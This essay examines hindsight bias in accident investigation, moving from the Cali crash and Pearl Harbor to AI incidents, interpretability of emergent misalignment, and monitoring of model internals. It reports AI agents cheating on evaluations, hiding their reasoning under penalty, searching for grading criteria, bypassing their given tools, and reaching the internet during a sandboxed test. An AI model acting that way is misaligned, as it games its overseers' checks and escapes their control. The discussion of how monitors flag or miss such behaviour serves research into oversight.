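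Asking this question has often helped investigators find causes that people can do something about. Woods and Cook describe how investigators in the 1940s blamed a series of military crashes on pilot error. In 1947, Fitts and Jones traced many of the errors to cockpit designs that led pilots to misread instruments or operate the wrong control. They also found that pilots often made the same mistakes without crashing, because they noticed in time or because nothing else went wrong. Better displays and controls could reduce these errors in a way that dismissing the pilots could not.

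The principle is weaker as a theory of behaviour. Dekker calls it an empirical regularity, but he defends it by saying that people would not do something that made no sense to them. By that reasoning, no action could count as evidence against it. It is better treated as a working rule that investigators must find out what someone knew before judging what they did.

Dekker turns the rule into a method. The investigator first writes down what happened, in order and in the language of the job, such as "the captain enters R" rather than "the crew loses situational awareness". They explain why the account begins where it does, because any first event has earlier causes, and divide a long sequence into episodes if necessary. For each episode, they work out what information was available and which parts of it people were probably using, given their goals and knowledge. They add psychological terms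 last and tie each one to particular evidence so that others can check the reasoning. Aeronautica Civil named a lack of situational awareness as a probable cause, but Dekker's method would treat this as a label for behaviour that still had to be explained.

A short version for Flight 965, with times from Aeronautica Civil, separates the crew's information from what investigators established later:

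| Time | What the crew had to go on | What investigators established later |
|---|---|---|
| 21:35 | Permission to fly to Cali and a request to report passing Tulua | Entering "direct Cali" had erased Tulua from the display |
| 21:36 | Calm wind and the offer of a more direct approach | Less than five minutes of flight remained |
| From 21:37 | A chart that marked Rozo as "R" and a computer that accepted "R" | The computer was steering towards Bogotá |
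| 21:38 | No sign of Tulua on the route ahead | Tulua was already behind them |
| 21:40 | A plan to head straight for Rozo | Mountains lay between the aircraft and Rozo |
| 21:41 | A ground warning, answered with full power and a raised nose | The speedbrakes were still out |

The middle column is partly guesswork because the flight recorder did not store which beacons the pilots had selected or what their map displays showed. Aeronautica Civil said this had hampered its work, and it could not establish which pilot had entered the R.

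### The causes depend on where investigators look

Investigators also start with an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the models behind eight investigation manuals. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several factors combine along a path that leads to the accident. The researchers conclude that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes then become the problems people set out to fix. Their evidence comes from the manuals, so a more direct test would be to give the same accident to teams using different models and compare the causes they name.

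An accident model also influences where investigators stop looking for causes. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the stopping point arbitrary because every cause has causes of its own. In the Cali case, an investigator could stop at the pilot who entered R without checking it. They could also go back to the company that compiled the database, which gave R to Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city, or further back to the Colombian government, which had assigned the same letter to both beacons. A separate line of causes leads to Boeing, which had developed software that kept points such as Tulua on the display, but this aircraft didn't have it. Aeronautica Civil's report includes all these facts, so missing information does not explain its emphasis on the crew.

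*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that even a major accident may fail to overturn a mistaken theory of safety, because people explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory.

Experiments on bias may miss much of the effect of an investigator's accident model, meaning their assumptions about how accidents happen. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) point out that earlier studies were unlike real investigations, where the investigator has to decide what information to get as well as how to interpret it. Participants in the experiments on outcome knowledge mostly received a finished description. Someone investigating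 an AI agent decides which logs to open and which activations to record, so their accident model can affect the result before they interpret anything.

Ezell and colleagues' framework for AI incidents is also an accident model, adapted from methods in aviation and other industries. Its chain of causes should keep investigators from stopping at the agent's last mistake, but they may still find it easier to think of causes that fit the framework's categories.

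### Prevention and responsibility

Investigators have good reason to ask what people could have done differently. They have to find causes that somebody can prevent, and a sympathetic account of why a crew flew into a mountain does not protect the next crew. After the Cali crash, blaming the crew evidently did not stop the US aviation regulator, the FAA, or Aeronautica Civil from looking for better equipment. The FAA's *Boeing 757-223* attributes the crash to human error by the crew, but also describes it as the catalyst for requiring terrain warning systems in transport aircraft. Aeronautica Civil named only the crew's failings as probable causes, but made 17 recommendations to the FAA, many of them about charts, computers and aircraft design.

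Dekker could accept all of this, because he objects to counterfactuals as explanations, not as a way of finding countermeasures. A harder objection is that explaining every action by its context may leave nobody responsible. Before the crash, American Airlines already required a pilot to check a new course and get the other pilot's approval before carrying it out. Following that rule might have prevented the wrong turn, because in simulator tests, entering R drew a dashed line off the edge of the map, towards Bogotá, before anyone confirmed the change. Dekker answers that written rules and actual behaviour almost always differ somewhat, even on flights that end safely. This is a reason to doubt that breaking the rule alone explains the crash, but the airline could still expect its pilots to follow it.

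Responsibility can also fall too heavily on one person. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" to AI. The term describes a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. One example is the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car accident, who had limited ability to take control. In the invented case of the deleted invoices, the engineer who started the agent could easily be blamed in the same way.

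Asking why the agent's action made sense would widen the inquiry to the people who wrote its instructions, set its permissions and trained it. They had reasons for their choices too, so the investigator could go on excusing people indefinitely. The investigator can avoid this by separating explanation from responsibility. The context explains why someone acted as they did, but it doesn't establish whether they met a duty they already had. The investigator can judge that without using the outcome.

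Even a well-explained cause may go unfixed. Lundberg and colleagues (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* and found a wide range of factors that kept identified causes from being remedied. These went well beyond the cognitive and political biases that earlier research had emphasised.

### What carries over to AI models

AI investigators can have much better records than the Cali team had. That team had to recover a memory card from the wreckage and install it in another flight computer to learn what route the crew had entered. They could not feed the recorded flight data directly into Boeing's simulators, so they never established for certain whether retracting the speedbrakes would have saved the aircraft. A developer with a complete log can recover the model's activations and restart the run from any point as often as necessary, neither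 of which is possible with a human witness.

This depends on the developer having kept the records that Ezell and colleagues list, including the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. An incident discovered two months after it happened might leave less evidence than Flight 965 did.

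Better records don't remove an investigator's knowledge of the outcome, and they provide more material to pick a pattern from. The Cali recording lasted half an hour, whereas a model computes thousands of activations for every word in an agent's log.

Dekker's question does apply to AI models, in a form that is easier to answer. The investigator asks what was in the model's context at each step. The context is the text the model had to work from, which consists of its instructions, the earlier conversation, and whatever its tools had returned. In the case of the deleted invoices, a note explaining the folder may have been on the server, but if the agent never opened the note, its warning was not in the context.

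Ezell and colleagues give a similar example, in which a coding agent fails to correct a bug because the software around it doesn't pass on all the error messages. An investigator who can see every message on the screen might wonder how the agent missed them. Dekker had to argue about what the Cali pilots could have noticed. Here, an investigator can use the log to establish what reached the model, but not whether the model used it. A warning may be in the context and have no effect on the next action, just as a pilot may have an instrument in view and not take it in.

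The cause of a model's failure may lie in its training rather than its context. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to the context, where someone had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator who read only the conversations would have seen the flattery but not its source. Training also affects how pilots act, but accident investigators can read the course materials and talk to colleagues. Developers often can't say what a model has learned from a change in training.

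The comparison with human reasons is also weaker because the local rationality principle assumes good faith. Dekker writes that people do not come to work to do a bad job. That is a fair starting point for airline pilots, but a model's aims may themselves be in question. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. An investigator can still usefully ask why cheating made sense in that situation, and the answer may lie in what training had rewarded. But the investigator cannot assume that the agent was trying to do what its user wanted.

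In the same research, penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. A model's written reasoning may therefore be less reliable evidence than the Cali cockpit conversation, in which two pilots were trying to tell each other what they were doing.

Some explanations of human behavior may not apply to a model. Woods and Cook note that machines, like people, have finite capacities and cannot consider everything relevant, so an agent can reasonably act on incomplete information. Aeronautica Civil, however, explained why the captain kept searching for Tulua by citing research that people narrow their attention under stress. An agent that repeats a failing command twenty times can look very similar in a log, but calling this panic would attribute it to a human psychological cause without evidence that anything like it happened inside the model.

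## How does knowing the failure shape which internal features are named as its cause?

An investigator who looks inside a model for the cause of a failure uses knowledge of that failure to choose which behaviour to explain, which runs to compare, how to score features, which high-scoring features to test and which of those to report. OpenAI researchers selected features in three ways to explain one kind of failure, and each way ranked a different feature first: a "toxic persona", a suppressed "assistant persona" and a "provocative" feature. This shows that the named cause depends on the selection rule, but it does not measure bias in the people who applied the rule.

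The failure, called emergent misalignment, is that a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject starts to behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

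### From two million features to ten

Wang and colleagues first defined a misaligned answer as one that showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power didn't count on its own, and they treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent. A second model graded the answers to 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Betley's team had chosen these questions because they might draw out bad behaviour.

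Wang and colleagues could have named a different feature as the cause if they had defined the failure differently. When they strengthened the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. They also examined a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero for misalignment but was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks. When they searched for features linked to those behaviours, they found a "deception" feature and a "description of crimes" feature.

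A definition can also group failures that have different causes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model may handle examples of the same task through different mechanisms. Similarly, "deleted something it shouldn't have" could easily cover both an agent that misread a folder name and one that read a warning correctly but carried on. A feature averaged over both runs might not explain either failure.

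The investigator then needs a baseline to compare the failure with. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using a better-controlled comparison. For instance, they compared a model trained on bad medical answers with the same model trained on good ones, so that changes due to medical text in general would cancel out.

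In the invented case of the deleted invoices, the investigator could compare the failed run with one in which the agent asked for permission. That would favour features related to caution. Comparing it with a run in which the agent deleted a folder of real junk would favour features that respond to the folder's contents. Knowing the outcome may also influence which comparison the investigator chooses. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) found that when people infer which alternative someone asking "why" has in mind, they rely mostly on what they think could have happened instead. Learning what did happen seems to change what people think could have happened.

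Wang and colleagues scored each feature by how much its average activation on the 44 questions rose after the bad training. They ranked all 2.1 million features and kept the top 1,000. They acknowledge in an appendix that this gives the method an unfair advantage, because a real auditor may have no questions that bring out the misbehaviour. They therefore ranked the features again using only samples of the training data. The toxic persona feature fell from 10th to 58th, and two of the ten features they eventually reported dropped out of the top 1,000.

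The four features with the strongest effects all stayed in the top 100, so the researchers could still have found them without the 44 questions. Knowing the failure mattered more for some of the weaker features, which they would not have tested without those questions. Even the second ranking used training data that the researchers knew to be bad, so it still relied partly on knowing the outcome.

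They next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength for each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The toxic persona ranked first, although nine other features had risen more in activation. Most of the others in the final ten concerned sarcasm or fiction.

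In each comparison Vetter and colleagues made, most of the 200 features that had risen furthest had no obvious connection with misbehaviour. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). One in five of these candidates produced emergent misalignment when steered.

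### The same failure under two other rankings

Wang and colleagues had looked at features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 whose activation had fallen most. Strengthening several of these made misaligned models behave well again. The feature with the largest fall was also the most effective, bringing misalignment below 1% while keeping incoherence below 1%. It responds to practical explanatory writing and is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, so OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature.

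Weakening the most effective of these assistant features in a normal model produced little misalignment, whereas adjusting the toxic persona feature could make a model more or less misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic features as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. Someone might say that the model had taken on a bad character if they saw only the features that increased, or that it had lost its usual character if they saw only those that decreased.

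Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features by attribution, which is each feature's estimated effect on the bad answers. This ranking can be very different from one based on change in activation, because training can make a feature much more active without that feature affecting the answer, and a feature that was already active before training can strongly affect the answer even if its activation doesn't change.

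They used a model trained to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. As in the earlier formula, a feature's estimated contribution to an answer, δ, is minus the product of two numbers at each token of the prompt. The first, g · d, is the change in the answer's loss for a small increase in the feature. The second, (a − ā) · d, is how far the feature is above or below its usual level.

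Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the acceptable answer's δ from the misaligned answer's, then average over tokens and pairs. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and only the gradients differ:

δ(bad) − δ(good) = −((g_bad − g_good) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose a feature is 3 units above its usual level, and g · d is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. The contributions are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. If the investigator had swapped the labels "bad" and "good", the feature would have scored −0.9 and been at the opposite end of the ranking. The calculation is mechanical once somebody has judged which answers count as failures.

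The top-ranked feature has a direction close to the one for the word "outrage". Dupre la Tour and Mossing then ranked features over 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature came first. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on their shortlists.

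GPT-5 summarised the passages that activate the feature most as long political argument and emotionally charged public commentary, and the steered answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named the feature "provocative", although "political commentary" would have fitted the passages and sounded much less like the cause of a chatbot's misbehaviour.

The report can also favour features that fit the failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing list nine of the top 15 features from the first ranking as examples, with associated words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan", but don't describe the other six. Selecting examples is normal in a short post, but a reader can't tell whether the omitted features would have supported the same account.

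### What steering can show

All three accounts rely on steering. If adding a feature's direction makes misaligned answers more common, the feature can produce misalignment. To show that it produced a particular incident, the investigator must also show that it was active at the time and that the behaviour would have been less likely without it. Strengthening a "recklessness" feature might well make the clean-up agent delete more folders, but the agent could still have deleted "archive_old" because of an ordinary feature for unused files.

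The strength of the steering also matters. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a feature that earlier researchers had linked to a model declining to answer questions about people and things it doesn't know. Strong steering raised the share of such non-answers from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Very strong steering can affect later parts of the network that the feature doesn't normally influence.

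Che and Li therefore recommend using values taken from real runs. An experimenter can copy a feature's value from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a matched prompt that does not, or copy the value the other way to see whether the behaviour disappears. They tried this in a Llama model with a direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Installing the unfamiliar value reproduced 89% of the difference in non-answers between the matched prompts, but taking it away removed only 7%. The direction could produce the behaviour almost by itself, but the behaviour hardly depended on it, perhaps because other components compensated when it was gone. The 7% is more relevant to explaining an incident because it measures how much the behaviour depended on the direction.

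Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason for the same caution. When Vetter and colleagues steered a normal model with the strongest feature they found, 62% of its answers were misaligned, while the bad training itself never produced more than 35%. In two of their four models, the feature that best produced misalignment did not consistently remove it when the model was already misaligned.

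Even a successful steering test doesn't single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small push v changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of how sensitive each output is to each activation. If another direction w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then

J(v + w) = Jv

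and nobody could tell v from v + w by reading the model's answers. There are infinitely many such directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also used two methods to derive steering directions for the same trait. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two directions were more than 90 degrees apart, but the resulting texts had similar scores. Their algebra is more convincing than this experiment, because two directions that both had very little effect would also produce similar scores.

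Wang and colleagues had better evidence than a single steering test. The toxic persona feature was active in all the emergently misaligned models they examined, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. But it didn't explain why some of GPT-4o's answers counted as misaligned after they trained it on ordinary human-written data. The feature was not very active in that model, and many of the answers were barely coherent. An investigator who knew only that the feature can cause misalignment could have blamed it for those answers too.

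### Competing explanations or parts of one mechanism

The toxic-persona and assistant-persona explanations are fairly compatible, because bad training could strengthen one persona and weaken the other at the same time. Vetter and colleagues saw both changes in all four of their models. OpenAI speculates that training a model into any new persona also suppresses its default one.

The provocative feature's role is less clear. It could overlap with the toxic persona or affect the answers by a separate route, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not compare the two directions. One test would be to weaken each feature separately and then both together. If weakening both helped no more than weakening one, they would probably share a route. If the effects added up, each feature would be contributing separately.

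Attribution could, in principle, have picked out the assistant features too. Suppose a feature is 3 units below its usual level and g · d is 0.2 for the bad answer, because more of the feature would make that answer less probable. Its δ is again 0.6. The formula gives a high score both to a harmful feature that is present and to a helpful one that is missing. An investigator looking for something bad inside the model may be inclined to report only the harmful features.

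Other explanations remain possible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, but acknowledges that further experiments are needed to separate this from a simple shift in the assistant's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which training a small set of added weights on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but training all the model's weights on the same data did not. Two models could therefore fail in similar ways for different internal reasons.

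A small network can have tens of thousands of valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

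They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might be carrying them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. With larger networks, the median number of explanations from the subnetwork method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

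These networks are tiny compared with GPT-4o, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, though they think somebody would have to show why. They also discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the behaviour. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to stop the deletions, since any feature that reliably stops them will do, but it isn't enough for an investigator who has to say what caused the loss of the invoices. If several explanations pass the same tests, the investigator has to choose between them on other grounds, and could easily choose the one that makes the best story about the known outcome.

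### Why starting from the failure is not a mistake

Investigators can't debug a deletion without knowing that something was deleted, and selecting features because they relate to the failure works much better than chance. Vetter and colleagues steered three of their models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same pool as their hand-picked candidates. At the best coherent setting, the random features made an average of 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. How far a feature's activation had risen did not predict how well it steered, and the researchers' knowledge of what misalignment looks like was more useful than ranking features by that rise.

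Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, defend debugging from a known failure as long as a test could disprove the resulting causal claim. They think many current claims don't meet this standard. The same intervention may alter several behaviours, or work on one input but not on a similar one, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour. The provocative feature, for example, came first in two separate rankings. This is good evidence that it matters, but a feature for extreme language might come first for many kinds of bad answer without explaining any of them in particular.

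Using the same evidence both to choose a feature and to confirm it is a mistake. If an investigator tests 1,000 features that have no effect, and each has a 1% chance of looking effective by luck, about ten will pass. Those ten will look like discoveries until somebody tests them again on new cases.

Wang and colleagues probably didn't find their ten features by luck. They chose the features for producing misalignment in a normal model, and the same features could also be used to reduce it in misaligned models. However, the main tests used the same 44 questions as the original ranking, so they are weaker evidence of how the features behave elsewhere.

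A high score does not make such tests unnecessary. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that could distinguish one kind of text from another. Several agents found features that did so almost perfectly, but very few of these features could reliably steer what a model wrote.

Researchers can also let results influence the selection rule. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) holds that they should fix the rule before looking at the outcome of an intervention. When its own experiments found nothing at one layer of a network, the paper kept that result instead of adding a new rule. By the same standard, the company in the invented case could choose a feature from the invoice run if it then tested that feature on other clean-up jobs, including ones that went well.

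### The people who read the features

These studies vary the selection rule and record which features it selects. They don't show whether the researchers would have chosen or described the features differently if they hadn't known what the models did.

There are theoretical reasons to expect that knowing the failure affects which features people name as its cause. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies the organisational theorist Karl Weick's theory of sense-making to tools that explain machine-learning models. In this theory, people look back at events from their present concerns, notice the cues that fit those concerns, and settle on a story that is plausible enough to act on. Kaur and colleagues connect this with hindsight bias and argue that an explanation does harm if people receive it before thinking about the model for themselves.

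Kaur and colleagues give the example of a radiologist using software that predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays. A heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction highlights the lungs, but also markings that reflect how the X-ray was taken and are associated with the disease only by coincidence. A radiologist who sees the map straight away may build a sensible story about the lungs and overlook the markings. An investigator who receives a ranked list with "toxic persona" at the top could similarly build a story around that feature and overlook those below it. Kaur and colleagues did not test this, and they offer their examples as illustrations of the theory.

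Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, considered how twenty biases might affect how people interpret much simpler models, made of if–then rules. They drew on general psychology and called for experiments specific to machine learning.

No published experiment appears to have given people the same model internals while varying what they knew about the outcome. The nearest is *Split the Labor* (2026), in which an automated reader assessed sources of information, not activations. The reader scored 0.534 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness when it had access to later evidence, and 0.587 when it did not. Hindsight could explain the drop if the reader gave early sources an importance that only became clear later. But the reader with later evidence also had more text to read, and the gap may be noise, so the researchers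 do not claim to know the cause.

The two-ending test suggested earlier for language-model reviewers would also work here. Two groups of analysts would receive the same activations and name the features behind the deletion.

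## How clear were the warning signs before the failure?

A sign that stands out after a failure may have been one of thousands beforehand, nearly all of which led to nothing. How clear a warning it was depends on how often the same sign appeared in runs that ended well, which an investigator can't learn from the failed run alone.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft launched a surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. American codebreakers had been reading secret Japanese messages for more than a year. Afterwards, the warnings seemed so plentiful that some people accused the commanders in the Pacific of criminal negligence, and others accused the president of a deliberate plot. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) offered a less sinister explanation. *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), a profile by RAND, the research institute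 where she worked, summarizes her explanation as a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

A signal is a piece of evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with it. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. To anyone who knows about the attack, this is obviously a request for targets. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila and Panama, and the Americans who read the Honolulu message could attribute it to Tokyo's liking for detail.

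Some of the noise that obscured the signs of the Pearl Harbor attack was good evidence of other Japanese attacks. In late November 1941, Washington warned its commanders that Japan might move within days, and named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. Japan did attack the Philippines and Thailand within hours of Pearl Harbor.

People can confidently sort messages into signals and noise only after they know what happened, so calling a message a signal in an incident report relies on knowing the outcome. The agent's remark about leftovers in the invented invoice case is such a signal, because agents on other servers may have written the same thing about real leftovers.

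Wohlstetter's explanation can also be used to excuse too much, because there is always some noise. The Honolulu request was unusually detailed, and a reader could have noticed that before the attack. To tell a missed warning from an ordinary message, an investigator has to ask how much more often such a sign appears before a disaster than at other times. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that returns to Pearl Harbor, applies this reasoning to an intelligence analyst who starts with a probability for each scenario, revises it as signals come in, and decides whether to raise the alarm or wait for more information.

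### How often the sign appears when nothing goes wrong

Someone investigating past failures sees P(sign | failure), the probability that a warning sign appears in a run that fails. This is easy to confuse with P(failure | sign), the probability that a run showing the sign will fail, which is what someone watching a run in progress needs to know.

Suppose a developer's agents run 10 million sessions, and the agent deletes something valuable in 100 of them. A feature researchers named "recklessness" is active in 90% of these failures and in 1% of all other sessions.

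| | Sessions that failed | Other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Feature not active | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

An investigator who starts from the 100 failures finds the feature in 90 of them. Someone watching for the feature beforehand would have flagged 100,089 sessions, of which 90 failed, so the probability of failure given the feature is about 0.09%, or one in 1,112. Ordinary sessions outnumber failures by almost 100,000 to one, so even the 1% of ordinary sessions with the feature far outnumber the 90% of failures with it.

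The feature is still useful, because it is 90 times as common in failures as in other sessions. A session with the feature has a one in 1,112 chance of being a failure, compared with one in 100,000 for sessions overall. Reading all 100,089 flagged sessions would turn up 90 failures, while reading the same number at random would turn up one on average. This makes the feature good for triage, which means deciding which sessions to read first. At a minute per session, though, reading the flagged sessions would take one person about 42 working weeks.

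A sign this weak can still be worth acting on if acting costs much less than a failure. Suppose pausing a flagged session to ask the user always prevents the deletion, and an average deletion costs the customer $10,000. The developer has to pause 1,112 sessions to prevent one deletion, so pausing is worthwhile if each pause costs less than about $9. Ignoring the sign could therefore have been a mistake even though the sign was a false alarm 1,111 times out of 1,112. To show that it was a mistake, the investigator needs the costs and frequencies that the engineer could have known then, which don't include the loss of seven years of invoices.

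Combining signs helps if they are independent. If a second feature had the same rates and was unrelated to the first, both would be active in 81 failures and about 1,000 ordinary sessions, so one in 13 sessions with both active would fail. But features with similar names often respond to similar text. If "recklessness" and "carelessness" are active in the same sessions, the second adds almost nothing, although a report that lists both will sound more convincing.

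An investigator can use control runs to estimate how often the feature is active in ordinary sessions. If it is inactive in all of 300 uneventful clean-up jobs, its rate in such jobs is probably below 1%, since a feature with a 1% rate would be inactive in all 300 only about one time in 20. A rate below 1% still doesn't make the feature a clear warning. Half of all flagged sessions would fail only if the feature were active in about nine ordinary sessions per million. Ruling out a higher rate would take more than 300,000 uneventful runs with the feature inactive in all of them.

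Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. Each time, the model was taking a cybersecurity test and had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed.

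It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these in a second pass and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Signs of internet access were therefore present in all four incidents, but also in roughly 2% of all the transcripts, or 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each incident. They helped narrow the search, but nobody could have treated a web address in a transcript as a warning of a break-in.

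Finding the four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found others. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it designed the search, so they were probably easier to catch than an incident of a kind nobody had seen.

### Two thousand ominous features

In the worked example, the feature was chosen before anyone looked. Someone opening a failed run often has no particular feature in mind and can look through all of them, so they are more likely to find one that looks suspicious just by chance.

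Suppose an autoencoder has two million features, of which 2,000 have ominous labels such as "concealment" or "disregard for consequences". For each of them, researchers set a threshold that its activation exceeds in only 1% of transcripts. Any one of these features crossing its threshold would look like a rare event. But

2,000 × 0.01 = 20

so an average transcript shows 20 of them. The investigator of the deleted invoices could expect to find about 20 ominous features in the log even if the agent had done nothing out of the ordinary. Twenty are plenty for a story about a reckless agent, and the investigator is unlikely to mention the other 1,980, which stayed below their thresholds.

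Whether the features tend to be active together doesn't change the average of 20, but it can greatly change the spread. If they were independent, the chance of a transcript showing none would be about one in 540 million. Real features do tend to be active together, so a transcript about fraud might show hundreds while one about holiday plans shows none. An investigator should therefore compare the failed run with other clean-up jobs on similar servers, because thirty ominous features may be normal for an agent that routinely deletes files.

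A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. If each feature exceeded its threshold in only one transcript in 200,000, the 2,000 features together would produce one alarm per 100 transcripts. But the developer would need a very large collection of ordinary transcripts to set such thresholds, and would miss failures in which the relevant feature was only moderately active.

### The training monitor for Claude Mythos Preview

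Anthropic faced this problem when it monitored the internals of Claude Mythos Preview during training. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated process built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts and used them to find matching features in a sparse autoencoder. Staff then added some features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

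Choosing concepts in advance partly protects against picking features to fit a known ending. The features that staff added later are less protected, so they need testing on transcripts other than the ones that suggested them.

The monitor regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged the transcript if this peak was in the 99th percentile for that feature relative to a calibration set, a reference collection that shows what is normal. If the training transcripts resembled the calibration set, about 1% of them would exceed each feature's threshold even if the model never misbehaved. Anthropic doesn't say how many features it monitored, but 100 features would produce an average of one flag per transcript.

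Using the highest activation also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. A feature that crosses its threshold at one token in a million, independently of the tokens around it, would flag 1% of 10,000-token transcripts but nearly 10% of 100,000-token ones. An agent that gets stuck and tries one workaround after another produces a long transcript, so some flags may reflect length more than anything the model was representing. Anthropic describes no adjustment for this.

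The company screened the flagged transcripts rather than treating every flag as a finding. A process based on Claude grouped the transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. It then filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the worst ones. The base rates justify this kind of triage, and the company presents the results as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring can be useful.

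The filtering limits what anyone can learn from the published cases, because it kept only those that combine an ominous feature with worrying behaviour. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for the criteria used to grade its task. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active while the model got around the tools it had been given and ran commands another way. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged transcripts at each stage, which a reader would need to learn how often the same features were active during harmless work.

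A third case is harder to interpret. The model had to change some code, which involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the training exercise, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this, but the result was a valid solution to the task.

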